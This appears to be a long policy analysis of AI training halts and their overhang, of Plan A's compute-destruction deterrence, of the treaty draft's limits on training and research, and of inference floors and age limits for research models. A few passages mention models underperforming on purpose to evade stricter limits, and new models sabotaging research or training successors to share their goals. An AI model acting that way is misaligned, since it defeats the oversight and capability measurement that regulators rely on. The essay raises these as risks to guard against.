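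Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet in which automation arrives suddenly and algorithms then double in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as today. The table gives the months until modeled capability rises without limit, though in reality it would stop at some physical limit. The last column is a further calculation for a ban on large training runs, explained below.

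| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining needed | Retraining, first run takes 100 days | Retraining, first run takes 30 days | Share of gains that must work without retraining under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months | 77% |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months | 67% |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months | 33% |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long, rather than 20% longer. The spreadsheet assumes that training runs are still long when research suddenly speeds up, whereas the 20% estimate assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as research accelerates. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if the first fully automated researcher takes three months to train. It could happen faster if training runs already took only a month, or if post-training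 and more efficient inference, which the note leaves out, gave large gains.

These figures describe a limit at the frontier fairly well, since developers could keep training new models of the same size. Forethought did not model a ban on large retraining, but its approach can be extended to cover one. The column without retraining assumes that developers can apply every improvement immediately. Under a ban, they could immediately apply only some improvements, such as better harnesses, more efficient inference and post-training.

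Let s be that share, on a logarithmic scale. Only that share reaches the AI that does the research, so progress speeds itself up when s × r is above 1, instead of when r is above 1. If it takes N doublings to double the pace, then r = N/(N−1), so s has to be above 1 − 1/N. With Forethought's central estimate of five doublings, more than 80% of all improvements would have to work without a large new run. A shortage of chips for experiments would make the condition stricter.

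Nobody has measured s. It may have been high during the rise of reasoning models, but it seems unlikely to stay above 80% for several years, because developers would be improving an ageing base model. A complete ban on large retraining would therefore probably prevent a software intelligence explosion under the central estimate, but not under the most aggressive ones. Research could still go faster than it does today, without the self-reinforcing acceleration of an explosion.

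A limit a hundred times below the frontier falls between these cases. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, legal runs would match the old frontier in under seven months. Retraining would also cause little delay, because a cluster that needed 100 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could in principle finish one of 10²⁴ FLOP in a day. Developers could then train a new generation whenever they had a better method. At that pace, a low limit would delay the loop by some months and then lose most of its effect.

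### Which parts of the loop a halt reaches

Whether an algorithmic improvement goes unused depends on how it would be applied to the AI that does the research and on where the limit on training is set.

| Route | Limit at today's frontier | Limit 100 times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Better harness or faster inference software | Intact | Intact |
| Post-training of an existing frontier model | Intact, or slowed if the limit counts it | Intact, or cut if the limit counts all the FLOP behind the model |
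| New model of legal size with better algorithms | Intact | Delayed until legal models surpass existing ones |
| Larger training run, and methods that need one | Cut | Cut |

The argument that algorithmic improvements would go unused during a halt is therefore mostly wrong if the limit on training is set at the frontier. If the limit is much lower, the argument is mostly right about new base models, probably for several years at the usual speed of research. It applies to post-training only if the rule also restricts post-training. Developers could still use any shelved improvements in the first large training run after the halt.

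The two routes that would remain under even a low, strictly counted limit would provide more and better-equipped copies of the same AI researcher. That is a modest gain until AI can do most of the research itself. Barnett worries about what happens after that point, when he thinks a model could drive rapid algorithmic progress "through inference alone". His plan lets people keep using existing models only if none of them can do this.

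## How large the jump would be when training resumes

When a training halt ends, developers can use both the algorithmic overhang and a hardware overhang in their next large run. The hardware overhang is the extra computing power from chips that companies bought during the halt. Companies may also have stored training data, such as practice tasks for reinforcement learning, text that existing models have written and records of how people use those models.

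Companies could stockpile generated data even under a very strict halt. The AI Futures Project has suggested a temporary rule requiring American companies to use all their chips to serve outside customers. It lists this stockpiling as one of the rule's biggest weaknesses.

These gains multiply, so the jump is

J = A × H × D

Here A is how much algorithms have improved since the halt began, H is how much more computation one run can use, and D is the gain from stored data. J is the ratio of the effective compute of the first large run after the halt to that of the last one before it. If effective compute grows by a factor of g in an ordinary year, the jump equals log J / log g years of ordinary progress.

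Nobody has estimated D. The usual measurements of algorithmic progress already count gains from better data, so D should cover only the data that companies would not otherwise have had. The figures below set D to 1. If stored data doubled effective compute, the jump would be about a quarter of a year larger.

### A three-year halt in numbers

In the invented example so far, training computation grew fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the current rate for frontier language models at fivefold, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Three estimates of algorithmic progress collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are all around three- or fourfold a year, so the example can keep its threefold rate. Effective compute then grows 15-fold in an ordinary year, a little faster than the 12-fold rate in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which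 was based on older Epoch AI figures.

In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* figures, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at that rate, and a company uses the same share of it for the same number of days, its largest possible training run grows about 16-fold over a three-year halt. That growth alone equals a year of ordinary progress.

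| Algorithmic progress during the halt | Gain from algorithms | In years of ordinary progress | Gain from algorithms and chips | In years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the usual speed | 2.3× | 0.3 | 36× | 1.3 |
| Usual speed | 27× | 1.2 | 420× | 2.2 |
| Double speed, with AI researchers | 729× | 2.4 | 11,400× | 3.4 |

If research continued at its usual speed, the first training run after the halt would bring 2.2 years of progress at once. AI would end up only about nine months behind where it would have been without the halt.

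Without a halt, AI researchers would also have sped up progress, to 45-fold a year. The jump equals about 2.5 years at that pace, so the 3.4 years in the last row do not mean that a halt would put AI ahead.

The results change little with the rate of algorithmic progress, because a higher rate also means more progress in an ordinary year. Epoch AI's tenfold guess makes the gain from algorithms 1,000-fold, but that is only 1.8 years of progress at the faster pace. The much higher rates that MIRI found are for catching up with existing models, so they matter less for a jump beyond the frontier.

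The fivefold annual growth in training computation may not continue. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that the computing power used for frontier runs grows only about 2.4-fold a year, close to the growth in the world's stock of Nvidia chips. Most of the rest came from longer training runs, which developers cannot keep extending. Without that extra growth, an ordinary year would bring 7.5-fold growth, and the jump in the middle row would equal the full three years of ordinary growth, so the halt would have no lasting effect on the level AI reaches.

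A single run could also use a larger share of the world's chips. Frontier labs probably don't own most of them, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. If a government gave one company twice its former share, the jump would grow by about a quarter of a year.

The jump would also be larger if construction stayed legal, because companies would have time to finish clusters much larger than any in use when the halt began. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a cluster and using it.

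These figures assume a limit far enough below the frontier that nobody has yet used the new methods to build a stronger model. If the limit is at today's frontier, developers will use most of the algorithmic gain in legal runs while it is in force. The jump when the limit ends would then come mainly from the chips, plus any methods that work only in larger runs.

### Why the first run might fall short

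Some of the new methods would fail at scale. Suppose the largest run before the halt used 10²⁶ FLOP and the limit during it is 10²⁴. After three years of chip growth, the largest possible run would use about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 1,600 times as much as the largest legal test. Developers are thought to test new methods within a factor of 100 of the full run's compute, so a careful company would train at one or two intermediate sizes before risking its whole cluster. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap would be only 16-fold, and the company could go straight to the largest run.

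AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, argues in *Cruxes for overhang* that a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a company that had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP the year before, because large runs teach engineers things that small ones don't. AI Impacts doesn't know how much better it would go.

The 27-fold gain may also be too high. One commenter on LessWrong compares algorithmic progress to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, which does not give it a thousand times as much fruit. Cheaper chips help with everything, but many algorithmic gains apply only to the kind of model being built at the time, so multiplying them over several years overstates the total.

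Training takes time, which would spread out the jump. If the first run, its post-training and the safety tests took six months, 2.2 years of progress would arrive in that time, more than four times the ordinary pace.

Research may also slow during the halt for lack of new frontier results. AI Impacts notes that better models lead to further progress by speeding up research, bringing in revenue, attracting investors and talented staff, and producing useful data. A training halt would weaken these effects, making a complete catch-up less likely, but it would not eliminate them, because companies could keep selling and using their existing models.

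More companies might also be competing at the frontier when the halt ends than when it began. A commenter on a related LessWrong post points out that rivals would have years to learn what the leading laboratories already know, and could then race them when training resumed. Fewer companies would have a large enough lead to proceed cautiously.

### Two models of what happens after a halt

AI Impacts describes two simplified models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and once training resumes, a company soon catches up to where it would have been without the halt. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a three-year halt delays later progress by three years. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

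In the table, the first model corresponds to a jump of three years and the second to no jump. The middle row's 2.2 years is nearly three-quarters of a full catch-up. The commenter who expected rivals to catch up guessed, without a calculation, that halting only the largest runs would leave 90% of the overhang problem. But if research were thoroughly halted, only the hardware would improve much.

One of AI Impacts' test questions is how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of computation. If it would have been much weaker, chips alone cannot return a company to the pre-halt trend, and the size of the jump depends on how much research continued during the halt. Work on the origins of algorithmic progress suggests a mixed answer, because the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, already existed in 2018, but later improvements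 in data and post-training did not.

People also disagree about whether the halt would enlarge the algorithmic overhang by pushing companies towards efficient methods they now neglect. In the discussion of *Cruxes for overhang*, a commenter argued that if some of those methods also worked at scale, models trained after the halt could be more capable than the same amount of computation would otherwise have made them. The author was sceptical, partly because staff who scale up training runs can't easily switch to inventing algorithms, though copies of a model could probably switch more easily.

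### The search for jumps in other technologies

Another AI Impacts post, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, looked for historical cases like a hardware overhang, in which progress stopped for a while and then caught up unusually fast. Many technologies depend on one crucial input, as AI depends on chips, vehicles on engines and large structures on steel, and they can improve through better design or a better input.

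Such cases were uncommon. Land speed records partly fit the pattern, but the fast progress didn't last, and few people have worked on breaking them.

One reader suggested warships as a comparison. The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 effectively stopped the building of new battleship fleets, and the treaty system collapsed in 1936. The American navy's tonnage grew nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945, and its carrier fleet grew more than eightfold, counting an escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one. The reader argued that aircraft had kept improving while few ships were being built, so each carrier was far more useful when construction resumed than it would have been before.

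The post's author checked tonnage figures for many navies from 1865 to 2011, which seemed to show a jump for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for any other great power. A specialist in naval history then persuaded the author that the figures were too poor to use, because they mixed warships with support vessels and ships in service with ships in reserve, and at some points seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. The specialist also argued that the United States would never have built more than thirty large carriers without a war against Japan, whatever the treaties had said. The author kept the original conclusion, since the size of a navy depends mostly on how threatened a country feels.

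That seems a fair reading of the naval case, but the search is weak evidence about AI. Governments have rarely halted any important technology by agreement, so there are few chances to see what follows. AI Impacts itself doubts that history contains a really good parallel, which would need an input that grew steadily until something outside the field stopped it.

The naval treaties may be more useful as evidence of behaviour during a halt. American designers got better performance out of ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan left the treaties. Under a limit on training runs, companies would probably work hard on efficiency in the same way, and some countries would probably cheat.

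### When a delay is worth a jump

AI Impacts calls the claim that slowing AI is bad because of overhang "far too strong". What companies could do without a limit doesn't matter as long as the limit stays in force and nobody gets around it. Even when the limit ends, the jump in the table's middle row is smaller than the halt that caused it.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what people can do with the time. Without a halt, AI reaches the post-halt level in 2.2 years, and people work with steadily better models in the meantime. With a halt, it takes at least three years, but people have only today's models to work with. Time with better models is probably worth more to safety researchers, who can study the systems that worry them, and to governments, which can see what is coming. The halt is still the better option if that time is worth up to about 1.3 times as much as time with today's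 models.

AI Impacts thinks time is most valuable near the end, when models are close to dangerous and people better understand what they face, and that jumping through those levels suddenly would be especially bad. Amodei thinks today's models are already good enough to learn from, which suggests that time with them is valuable too. On either view, a smaller jump makes the halt much easier to defend. If the jump were only half a year, three years with today's models would be worthwhile unless time with better models were worth more than about 5.6 times as much.

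### Resuming in stages

A jump also requires the limit to end suddenly. AI Impacts lists several ways this could happen: a law expires without renewal, a court strikes it down, or a foreign breakthrough frightens a government into repealing it. AI Impacts therefore advises governments to plan what follows a limit before imposing it, and prefers a gradually rising limit over one that simply ends.

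Raising a limit on FLOP would not by itself prevent a jump. If regulators at first allowed runs only as large as the last one before the halt, and algorithms had become 27 times more efficient, the first such run would still bring 1.2 years of progress at once. To prevent this, regulators would have to start with a limit 27 times lower, but they could only guess at that number until someone had trained a large model with the new methods.

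Proposals for staged resumption are based on what models can do. Plan A, for example, sets a rising ceiling on capabilities. hardlyworking1 notes in *Executive summary* that training would resume only after long negotiations over a joint system of rules.

If the United States acts alone, the AI Futures Project suggests going from a complete stop to a small allowance of computing power for training, which the government would adjust as it measured the results. The government might use something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests that companies could not train for. A company might make its models underperform on purpose to avoid stricter limits. Auditors could try to detect this by training the models further on research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appeared.

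Staging limits how fast companies use the overhang but does not remove it. In the example, better algorithms and chips make it possible by the end of the halt to train models 420 times better than existing ones, and that limit keeps rising 7.5-fold a year. If regulators then let actual models improve at the ordinary rate of 15-fold a year, the gap halves each year and takes almost nine years to close. If they allow less than 7.5-fold, the gap widens. Until the gap closes, any country or company that left the agreement could make a large jump.

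### Fewer chips to sprint with

Freezing the chip stock shrinks the jump because the largest possible training run no longer grows much and researchers have fewer chips for experiments. In the equation from Whitfill and colleagues with β = 1, algorithms that had been improving threefold a year improve 4.3-fold over three years instead of 27-fold. The jump falls from 2.2 years to about half a year, unless AI researchers make up for the missing chips.

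More chips would also speed up AI progress after the jump. Forethought's criticism of Plan A compares the data centres built under the agreement to dry tinder stacked beside a fire. Under the plan, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the chips make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year with 2030's computing power would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

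Forethought suggests starting with a ban on new chip factories and data centres for AI while companies slowly improve the software. If that turned out to be unsafe, governments could allow more chips later. A country that had started by building data centres would find it much harder to change course, because almost nobody would agree to demolish them.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative that he would be very happy with. He prefers Plan A because nobody can undo the invention of an algorithm and the extra chips would be useful for safety and the economy.

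How much the tinder matters depends on what would happen without an agreement. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, a faster one is hardly worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise exist. People who think research depends heavily on chips therefore have an especially strong reason to limit the number of chips during a halt.

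### Destroying the chips if the agreement fails

Plan A would let the chips accumulate but make sure that rivals can destroy them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that the threat of sabotage could work like nuclear deterrence. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Plan A's version, mutually assured compute destruction, builds the means of sabotage into an agreement from the start.

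In Kokotajlo's example, companies that were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033 because of the chips built in the meantime. The United States and China would therefore each need a way to disable the other's new data centres. They could design the chips to stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. A cruder method that is harder to cheat is to put the American data centres in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, or in other willing countries, where the rival could quickly seize them. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would wreck the chips before letting a rival have them, which would have the same result as a missile strike on Northern Virginia with less risk of a world war.

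The plan is meant to make the destruction so costly to both sides that a country would do it to stop a rival's intelligence explosion, but not over a tariff.

Forethought doubts that threatening a cheating country's data centres would work. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks or less, noticing it even a few days late could leave too little time to respond, and the country could copy out its model weights and methods before losing the data centres. On the delay, Kokotajlo says that under Plan A, companies would publish their research logs in real time, so rival companies and foreign governments would notice quickly.

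Forethought's more serious objection is that a country has a reason not to destroy its rival's chips, since it must expect to lose its own. To keep the rival from soon rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which could make up most of the physical economy by the late 2030s.

China would have a further reason to hesitate. Under the plan, it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. If both sides destroyed their new chips, they would be left with their older stored chips, and China has only a tenth as many of those as the United States. Forethought's possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval, which many people would find at least as alarming as the problem.

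Kokotajlo accepts that countries might be "too chicken" to act if they thought a rival's project was probably safe. He argues that the world would still be better off than without an agreement, because it would have had several years of slower progress in which to judge the danger. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, criticizes the plan for describing the stalemate in detail without giving a real procedure for making decisions within it. Governments that are less able to settle a dispute must choose sooner between giving way and destroying the chips.

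*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a July 2026 analysis, estimates how long attacks on data centres and chip factories would delay superintelligence in an open race, when the country under attack keeps trying to build it. Across a range of attacks, the delay is roughly one to five years, and never more than three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. Destroying even 90% of existing chips achieves little by itself, because new ones soon replace them. The peak delay from destroying the main chip factories is nearly ten times as long, but this works best early, before most of the necessary chips exist. A government could also give nearly all its surviving chips to its leading company, which would almost cancel out some of the attacks. Plan A avoids part of this problem if both countries destroy factories as well as data centres and neither rebuilds.

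In the three-year example, destroying the chips would reduce the possible jump from 420-fold to 27-fold, but it would not reduce the algorithmic overhang. Forethought points out that companies under Plan A would publish even the algorithms that governments forbid them to use, so a country that broke away could apply all of them almost at once on its remaining chips.

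## Proposals to limit research and the use of existing models

Several proposals would also restrict research that a training halt would leave legal. They would limit the topics that people and AI systems may study, the share of its chips that a company may use for research, or which AI models may be used for it. The treaty draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has the most detailed limits on topics. The AI Futures Project proposed limits on chips and models in its August 2026 paper on pacing the American frontier.

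### The treaty draft's limits on training

The treaty draft has separate limits for pretraining a new model and for training a finished one further.

| Size of the run | Pretraining a new model | Further training of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

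Training here means anything that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a run needs approval, the developer must first show inspectors all the code and training data. Inspectors from the United States and China at the data centre must then approve it in writing, and either country can refuse. A technical body set up under the treaty can stop the run later if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

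The 10²³ FLOP limit on further training is a response to the many strong models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each, and anyone can download many of them. Nobody can recall the downloadable models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications to them. The limit is tight by current standards. Cursor's further training of Kimi K2.5 would have exceeded it about 300-fold if the base model took 10²⁵ FLOP.

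The limits apply to single runs, and the draft has no rule for adding up several runs on the same model. Somebody with the 16 unmonitored H100s that the draft allows could download a strong model and add just under 10²² FLOP of training every week without telling anybody. Over a year, that would total about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, five times the limit. An actual treaty would need to count the runs together.

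Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue despite the treaty, so the technical body would keep testing the models that people train legally. It would also watch for better ways of prompting older models, which can raise their scores without further training. In an emergency, its director could immediately tighten the limits for 30 days. Keeping the tighter limits longer would require both the United States and China to agree.

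### What Article VIII bans

Article VIII of the draft extends the treaty to research. It restricts work that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify, and names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the computation it needs
- methods for training a model on scattered machines outside monitored data centres, or for getting round the FLOP limits
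- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models or robots for specific jobs, would stay legal as long as it doesn't make AI more capable in general.

Scher and colleagues propose a research division with a representative from every member country. It would sort restricted work into "prohibited" research, which nobody may do, and "controlled" research, which people may do if their government monitors it and the division can review it. Scher and colleagues do not specify which work belongs in which group. Researchers could ask the division to clarify or move the boundary, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research.

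A ban on research into better general training methods would cover the parts of the research loop that a training halt misses. It would apply whether people wrote the code themselves or had a model do it. If someone found a better method anyway, companies could not legally use it in training runs above 10²² FLOP, because those runs could use only methods on an approved list.

In the draft *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), lead author Scher guesses that a ban on frontier AI research would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because criminal penalties and social stigma would deter most people and investors would leave. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to effort, it would take 42 years or more, instead of about four, before a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one of today's frontier runs of 10²⁶. Scher calls the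 estimate speculative. It also measures effort rather than research output, and a few people directing many copies of a model could produce a lot of research with little effort.

Article VIII restricts only training methods with "significant" or "dramatic" effects, which leaves a gap because AI advances mostly by small steps. A 5% gain in efficiency is not dramatic, but 23 successive gains of that size triple efficiency. The division could treat a series of small gains as one large one, but it would need to anticipate the series.

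A broader version of *Article VIII*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem. It restricts any improvement to frontier models' methods that makes the models more capable, or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also covers all research on kinds of AI other than machine learning, such as the brain-like designs that worry Byrnes. But it would restrict a lot of harmless work, including engineering that only makes a chatbot cheaper to run. It would probably stop more progress than the narrower version, though it seems harder to defend in public.

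Neither version stops people from using the models they already have. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling access, though customers who used a model for prohibited research would break the rules. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not good enough at research for this to matter much. They acknowledged that checking what a model is being used for is far harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one. Anthropic's agents have since outdone human researchers in the experiment on weak supervisors, so this gap now matters much more. Scher's 2026 paper lists possible remedies, such as monitoring what models are asked to do and letting chips run only approved models.

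### Freedom of inquiry

Scher and colleagues defend their proposed research ban mainly by arguing that the alternative, monitoring everybody's computers, would be more intrusive. They hope the ban would do almost no damage outside AI but concede that it might have to be broad within the field. They also reject the charge that their treaty would help authoritarian governments. They think that if a private company builds superintelligence first, one to ten people might control it.

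That argument depends on the case that superintelligence is dangerous. People who think superintelligence is unlikely, or that researchers can make it safe as they develop it, have no reason to accept a ban on teaching a subject in order to prevent it.

American courts would be another obstacle. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the First Amendment protects AI research at universities, and probably protects company research too, perhaps less strongly. A law that classified AI research as secret would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such laws are unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Whether misaligned AI meets that test may depend on whether a judge believes forecasts of the harm it would cause.

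The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop The Progressive from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The law on software is also unsettled. Byrnes mentions a US attempt to control an encryption algorithm, which a court found unconstitutional, but Mark and Scher point out that the ruling is not binding. The government withdrew before the Supreme Court could hear the case.

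Their analysis is about secrecy, so it applies most directly to the treaty draft's bans on publishing and teaching, and less clearly to a ban on running experiments.

Scientists have sometimes withheld their own results. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others held back several papers on nuclear fission, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The episode shows how much one missing result can matter. But in that case one side was keeping a secret from the other, whereas a treaty would require both to give up the research.

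The objection is weaker when a rule restricts AI systems rather than people. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects what a person writes with the help of a language model, but does not give the model any rights. Scher adds that closely monitoring AI systems that do research raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring human researchers. A company would still argue that its agents are tools for its own staff. That argument seems reasonable while people choose the research questions, but it becomes harder to make as the agents choose more of them.

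### Inference floors

An inference floor requires a company to give outside customers a minimum share of its computing power, but does not restrict what the company can study with the rest.

The simplest version of the AI Futures Project's proposal is a floor of 100%, which would reserve all of a company's chips for its customers. The company would have to leave idle any chips they didn't need. This is much stricter than a training halt because the company also couldn't run experiments or use its own AI agents for research. The project thinks the government could impose this rule with almost no preparation, but recommends it only as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

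The proposal describes two main loopholes. Staff could keep improving the software that runs existing models, which would let the same chips run more research agents once the floor ended. Companies could also stockpile training data. For example, they could save their customers' conversations, or have an outside firm use their models to generate practice tasks and send back the best ones. The project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on anything they collect while serving customers.

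Another gap is how customers use the models. A university or a small company with its own chips could pay for a frontier model and use it as a researcher, and this would count as ordinary service under the floor. Two frontier companies might also buy research help from each other. Neither could use it to run large experiments, but both could prepare a long list of ideas to test later.

A 100% floor would also stop safety experiments, so the project's longer-term version divides the chips. At least 70% would serve customers and at least 25% would go to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo also suggested a simpler split of 80% for customers and 20% for all research and development.

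The earlier example of a company with 100 units of chips, 50 used for customers and 50 for training and experiments, gives a rough idea of the effects. The last column of the table below uses the equation from the analysis of a 90% cut in chips, with β between 1 and 2, and assumes that the company's chips and staff stop growing.

| Rule | Units left for making AI more capable | Progress slows by a factor of |
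|---|---|---|
| 80% for customers | 20 | About 2 |
| 70% for customers, 25% for safety, if a fifth of the safety work also helps capability | 10 | 3 to 3.6 |
| The same split, if none of the safety work helps capability | 5 | 5 to 6.3 |
| 100% for customers | 0 | Progress nearly stops |

The second row uses the project's own assumption that safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% of the chips would. The project ran its model with the rule starting at the Automated Coder milestone and concluded that a constant split gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The project would prefer to gain most of that time later, when it is worth more because models are stronger and more dangerous and can also help with safety research.

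A fixed share also limits research less as the company's total computing grows. If its chips triple every year, its research computing grows from 5 units back to the 50 it had before the rule in just over two years. Progress would then return to roughly its old speed, about two years behind schedule, according to the equation from Whitfill and colleagues. To keep slowing research, the government would have to raise the floor repeatedly or also freeze the number of chips. The project does propose that regulators adjust the shares as they measure what new models can do.

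### Telling safety research from capability research

Any rule that favours safety research needs some way to recognise it. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find this very difficult, because companies know far more than regulators do and most research advances both safety and capabilities. For example, Anthropic has tested how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. People may need such a method to control AI systems that are cleverer than they are, but a company that can train a strong model with feedback from a weak one also has a cheaper way to make a strong model.

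The project would require publication instead of sorting the research by type. The company would have to publish the results of everything it runs on its safety chips, along with the code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that would reveal how its models are built. If it used those chips to make better AI, its competitors would get the improvement for free. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to keep more secret, but the auditors would refuse if this hid an advance in capability.

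This probably works less well than hoped. The argument is that a company doing capability research on these chips would pay the whole cost and share the benefit. But under a floor, the company has to use the chips for published research anyway, so it loses nothing by choosing a project that also improves its products, even if rivals can copy the result. A company that cares little about safety might well pick the more commercial project every time, and somebody would have to judge when it had gone too far.

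The project has a partial safeguard against this. It would begin with a floor of about 5%, low enough not to be a concern even if all of it went to capability, and raise it to perhaps 25% only if the research proved useful for safety. The proposal acknowledges that, if the research had to be open, companies might not test safety methods on their latest models for fear of revealing how they work. Companies could give the chips to independent safety organisations instead. According to the proposal, a second approach would be nearly as good. The research would stay private, and auditors would check that it was about safety and estimate how much it would improve the company's models.

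Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, likes the idea of a minimum for safety work but sees obvious problems in defining it. He is more interested in another of the project's options, a cap on risk. Independent assessors with full access to a company would estimate the chance that its work leads to a catastrophe, and the government might require this to stay below, for example, 1% a month. A company could then do any research it could show was safe. This removes the need to sort research but requires a harder judgement about the future. The project admits that companies would press the assessors to be lenient and that a hostile government could use the system against a company it disliked.

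Allowing safety research, and being able to recognise it, could also make a pause agreement last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival countries to pause frontier AI. As computing power grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, and eventually the agreement is no longer worth keeping. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. If both countries do matching safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts more than 25 months. These figures come from invented inputs. The benefit depends on each country being able to tell that the other's research really is about safety.

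### Only older models may do research

The AI Futures Project also suggests limiting which models may help with AI research. Its best guess at a rule is that companies could use a model for this only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. Training and experiments would continue, and customers could use the newest models immediately. The rule would delay only the last step of the loop, in which a better model takes over the research. Anthropic's 14-day wait works the same way.

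If the gain in engineers' speed doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimates, a nine-month-old model would give a gain roughly 3.5 times smaller than the latest model would. Engineers today would be about 1.3 times as fast instead of twice as fast. At the Automated Coder milestone, they would be about 6.5 times as fast instead of 20 times. These figures probably overstate the difference, because the rule would slow progress and because engineers can use an old model with new tools.

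The delay matters more when progress is fast. If the gain doubled every month, a nine-month-old model would provide almost none of the current gain. Similarly, in the project's modelling, the age limit allows faster progress than the split of chips while AI is weaker, and slower progress once it is stronger. The authors therefore hope that people who doubt an intelligence explosion will accept the rule, since they would expect to lose little by it. They also like that a new model would have fewer early chances to sabotage research or to train its successor to share its goals.

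The rule depends on knowing when training has finished, which a reader of the AI Futures Project's paper thought would be hard to decide. Companies update their models all the time. If every update restarts the nine months, a company cannot fix a flaw in its research model without losing the use of it. If updates don't count, a company can keep improving an old, legal base model by post-training, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Limiting how much further training each model may have, as the treaty draft does, would narrow this gap.

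The same reader worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned. Public use would provide some of that feedback, but customers do not usually give a model as much freedom as a company gives its own research agents.

Auditors would also have to decide whether work counts as AI research. According to the project, this is feasible with some practice, and it is probably easier than deciding whether the research is about safety. Auditors would have to make that second judgment too if the rule exempted safety work, but without an exemption, safety researchers would also have to use old models. The project suggests allowing new models only on the chips reserved for published safety research, and banning AI-assisted safety research everywhere else.

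The age limit works poorly alongside a training halt. When nobody can train a stronger model, the best existing one soon becomes nine months old, and companies can then use it freely. A limit on the capability of research models would not expire in this way. The project mentions that alternative, as well as a complete ban on using AI for AI research.

### One safety experiment under each rule

The table shows what would happen under each rule if a company wanted to repeat Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors.

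| Rule | Could the company run it? | Who decides whether it is safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt only | Yes | Nobody |
| Treaty draft, Article VIII | Only if the research division does not prohibit it | The research division, in effect |
| 100% inference floor | No | Nobody |
| 70% for customers, 25% for safety | Yes, if it publishes the results | Auditors, mainly when the company wants secrecy |
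| Nine-month age limit | Yes, with an older model | Nobody, unless safety work is exempt |

Article VIII depends most on the judgement of officials. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to last until alignment research has had years of success, but Article VIII has no exemption for that research. The division could class it as controlled and let it continue under supervision. If its members were too cautious, they might prohibit the work most likely to let the treaty end. If they were too lenient, companies would describe other research as alignment work.

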